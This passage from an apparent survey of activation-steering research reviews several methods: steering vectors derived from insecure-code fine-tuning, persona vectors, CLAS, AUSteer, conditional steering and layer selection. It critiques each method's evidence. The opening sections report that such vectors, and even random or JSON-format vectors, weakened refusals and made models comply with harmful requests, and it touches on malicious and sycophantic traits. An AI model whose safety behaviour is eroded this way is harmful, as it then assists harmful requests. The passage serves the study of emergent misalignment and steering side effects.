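Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B with LoRA on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same requests, without the answers, and averaged the differences between the two models' activations to get one vector per layer. They tripled these vectors and added them to the original model's activations at layers 22 to 25, on the prompt and for the next three steps of the answer. As a control, they repeated the procedure with 6,000 secure answers.

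The table shows the percentage of answers that were both harmful and coherent on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 requests) and HEx-PHI (300 requests).

| Model | StrongREJECT | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 19.8 | 28.7 |
| Original with insecure-code vectors | 23.3 | 35.3 |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 9.9 | 15.0 |
| Original with secure-code vectors | 0.0 | 0.0 |

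The vectors from insecure code made the original model comply with harmful requests unrelated to programming. The vectors from secure code never did, and nearly all the answers they produced were coherent, so incoherent output can't explain the lack of compliance.

The model fine-tuned on secure code did give some harmful answers. Earlier work had shown that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, but the average shift in activations evidently doesn't reproduce that effect. The weakening may depend on the input in ways that cancel out in an average. The secure-code vectors may also be shorter and so have a weaker effect. Cao and colleagues didn't rescale the vectors to a common length, and they tested the secure ones at only one strength.

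They conclude that steering causes more severe misalignment than fine-tuning, because the insecure-code vectors produced more harmful answers than the fine-tuned model on all six models they tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, the StrongREJECT scores were 20.5% with the vectors and 0.6% with fine-tuning. But at the steering strength they used (α = 3), the edit is three times the average change that fine-tuning made at the steered layers, so the comparison isn't like for like. The result also seems unstable. On another model, the insecure-code vectors scored 23.3% on StrongREJECT in one test and 33.6% in a separate test with the same layers and strength. That difference is larger than the one between steering and fine-tuning on the same model.

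The test mainly shows that steering weakened refusals across many topics. This differs slightly from emergent misalignment as Betley and colleagues described it, in which fine-tuned models could give harmful answers to ordinary open-ended questions while still refusing harmful requests. Dunefsky and Cohan, whom Cao and colleagues cite, came closer to the original phenomenon in 2025, when they found that vectors for vulnerable code also produced harmful answers to unrelated open-ended prompts.

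A vector can weaken refusals even if it wasn't derived from harmful data. Cao and colleagues report that Xiong and colleagues found that vectors for producing a structured format such as JSON made attacks on the model's safety training more successful. Korznikov and colleagues found that even random vectors could increase compliance with harmful requests. Anyone who steers a coding assistant towards security should therefore also test how it responds to requests unrelated to code.

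### Steering during training

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, compared steering a finished model with steering it during training. The researchers fine-tuned models on data that made them more malicious, more sycophantic or more likely to invent facts. Subtracting a trait's vector while the finished model ran reduced that trait, but subtracting it more strongly also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

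Their alternative adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the shift that the data would otherwise teach the weights to produce, training changes the weights less in that direction. This method limited the trait while preserving more of the MMLU score than subtracting the vector after training. However, it requires control over the training and can't correct a model that has already been fine-tuned.

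### Strength that depends on the context

A fixed vector pushes equally hard whether or not the text calls for it, and so do DuoSteer's two vectors. Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS), the method by Hsu and colleagues, computes the strength from the current activation instead:

h ← h + (c · h + b) d

Here d is an ordinary steering vector of length one. Each layer has its own vector c and number b. Both start at zero, and gradient descent adjusts them until the model assigns a high probability to ten example answers. If c stays at zero, this is ordinary steering with strength b.

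With mean-difference vectors, CLAS raised average accuracy over 11 tasks from 69.0% to 82.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 75.9% to 77.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. With vectors from a nonlinear classifier, its average gain over four models was 34 points on step-by-step maths and 35 on avoiding repetition. The gain was 1.5 points on shifting sentiment, where a fixed steering strength already worked well, and CLAS did nearly 5 points worse on writing in an overly complex style.

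Two further tests suggest that much of the improvement comes from training on example answers, not just from varying the strength. Hsu and colleagues tried DSAS, which multiplies a fixed strength by the output of a probe that detects when to steer. With the classifier vectors, DSAS beat ordinary steering by at most 2.6 points on any model. They also ran CLAS with random directions in place of the steering vectors. On Qwen, this reached 72.4%, while ordinary steering with the classifier vectors reached 65.1%. On the three Llama models, it did worse than ordinary steering but far better than random directions at a fixed strength.

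The reported standard deviations measure differences between models, not between prompts. For maths, the deviation was 32 points with CLAS and 31 with a fixed strength. Hsu and colleagues don't report how many prompts got a worse answer than before, so it is unknown whether CLAS reduces the share of anti-steerable inputs.

CLAS is also similar in size to a small form of fine-tuning, a rank-one LoRA update. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it trains 4,097 numbers and uses a steering vector with another 4,096, for about the same total as LoRA. The main difference is that LoRA also trains the direction, as Heyman and Vandeputte's method does. Like LoRA, CLAS needs complete example answers and a backward pass through the network, but it also needs labelled prompts.

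Like ordinary steering, CLAS uses a direction with a known meaning. The classifier vectors detected their concepts with 93–97% accuracy, averaged over the layers, compared with 70–74% for directions learned by LoRA. Training CLAS is also faster than searching for a fixed strength, taking under three minutes per task on Qwen instead of an hour.

### Editing fewer numbers

Adding a vector to the whole residual stream changes thousands of numbers, many of which may have nothing to do with the behaviour. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, edit at most 100 of these numbers. They reason that each entry of an activation multiplies one column of the next weight matrix, and that different columns make different output tokens more likely, so editing all the entries together mixes helpful and harmful changes.

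Llama 2 7B answered 70.5% of yes-or-no questions correctly without steering and 71.6% when inference-time intervention edited one whole attention head. Editing only the best of the 32 entries tried in that head raised accuracy to 74.5%, but editing some of the others lowered it. Some of the best entry's lead may be luck, because it was picked from 32.

Their method, AUSteer, ranks entries by how often they are higher in the positive text of a contrastive pair than in the negative one. An entry that is higher in nearly all pairs, or lower in nearly all, ranks above one that is higher in half. If an entry x is higher in a share r of the pairs, and r is more than half, AUSteer replaces it with

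x ← (1 + αr) x

For entries that are usually lower in the positive texts, it reduces x in proportion instead. With r = 0.9 and α = 0.5, an entry of 2 becomes 2.9. Feng and colleagues see an advantage in scaling because it follows the existing activation and keeps its sign. But with the same settings, −2 becomes −2.9, which lowers an entry that is usually higher in the positive texts. The method therefore seems best suited to entries that rarely change sign.

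Gemma-2-9B averaged 78.2% accuracy on five sets of commonsense and maths questions without steering, 81.1% with contrastive activation addition and 84.0% with AUSteer applied to the feed-forward layers. When the researchers replaced AUSteer's input-dependent scaling with a fixed mean difference, its accuracy fell by 1.9 points, so most of its gain over the unsteered model did not depend on adapting to the input. The main results are averages, so they don't show how many answers steering made worse.

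AUSteer had almost no effect in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, changing concept expression by −0.01 points on both models. It could edit only ten activation entries in this test, which measured whether it could introduce a topic rather than strengthen a skill. AUSteer multiplies entries, which barely changes those close to zero, so it may be able to strengthen a skill the model is already using but not introduce a new topic.

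### Steering only when a condition holds

Conditional steering leaves the vector unchanged but applies it only to some inputs. Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) first averages the activations of example inputs that meet some condition. It then applies the steering vector to a new input only if that input's activation is similar enough to the average. This should avoid side effects on inputs that don't need steering, if the condition correctly identifies them.

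Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, adapted the idea to logical arguments. Language models, like people, tend to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. A fixed vector reduced this bias on most of the eight models tested. But on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, no strength α between −3 and 3 improved the combined measure of accuracy and bias when the prompt contained no worked examples. The sign of α affected accuracy on valid and invalid arguments differently, so a single setting could raise accuracy on one kind and lower it on the other.

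Valentino and colleagues' solution, K-CAST, stores the activations of labelled training arguments. For a new argument, it finds the k stored activations most similar to that argument's activation. If most of these come from valid arguments, it subtracts αv, and otherwise it adds αv. They report that conditional steering reduced the bias on models that had not responded to a fixed vector and raised accuracy by up to about 15 percentage points.

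It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from steering. The condition is whether the argument is valid, which is also the question the model has to answer. The stored examples therefore supply a guess at the answer, and the vector pushes the model towards it. A useful comparison would be to skip the model and take the majority label of the stored examples as the answer. Conditions that differ from the task, such as whether a request involves a database, would avoid this problem.

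Valentino and colleagues examined valid and invalid arguments separately, which reveals some of the variation that an overall average hides, but they did not examine the effect on each argument. K-CAST also needs a store of labelled examples, which it searches for every input. Although it doesn't train any weights, it is much more complicated than steering with a single vector computed from a few dozen pairs.

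### Finding the layer with fewer tests

Other remedies leave the edit unchanged and reduce the computation needed to choose good settings. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the discriminability index d′ to choose the layer. This index measures separation along the steering vector, and Braun and colleagues had used it to compare behaviours. It can be computed at every layer from the activations already recorded to build the vectors, so it requires no extra runs.

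The tests covered five behaviours on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. A full search tried five steering strengths at each of 22 layers, which took 110 runs. Trying only the three layers with the highest d′ took 15 runs and achieved a median of 97% of the full search's improvement on multiple-choice questions. Trying only the top layer took five runs and achieved 83%.

The shortcut didn't always work. For hallucination on Gemma, steering raised the rate of intended answers from 32% to 76% at the best of the three layers, but the full search reached 96%. For sycophancy on Llama, the chosen layer gave 82%, slightly below the 86% without steering. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so small differences may be due to chance. The method also doesn't choose the steering strength, so finding it still requires trying several values and grading the results.

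Hundia and colleagues repeated the test with free text, using vectors built from the model's own answers. The three layers with the highest d′ achieved a median of 90–100% of the full search's improvement, depending on the tokens used to build the vector. This is encouraging because most other evidence on predicting the success of steering comes from multiple-choice questions. But at best, the method finds good settings for a fixed vector, which may still backfire on some inputs.

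They therefore also tried to predict success on individual inputs. They measured where an activation lies along the line between the negative mean (−1) and the positive mean (1). If this position reliably predicted success, an operator could steer only the inputs likely to benefit. On multiple-choice questions, it predicted success for behaviours with a high d′ but not a low one. In free text, the predictions were inconsistent across behaviours, models and the tokens used to build the vector.
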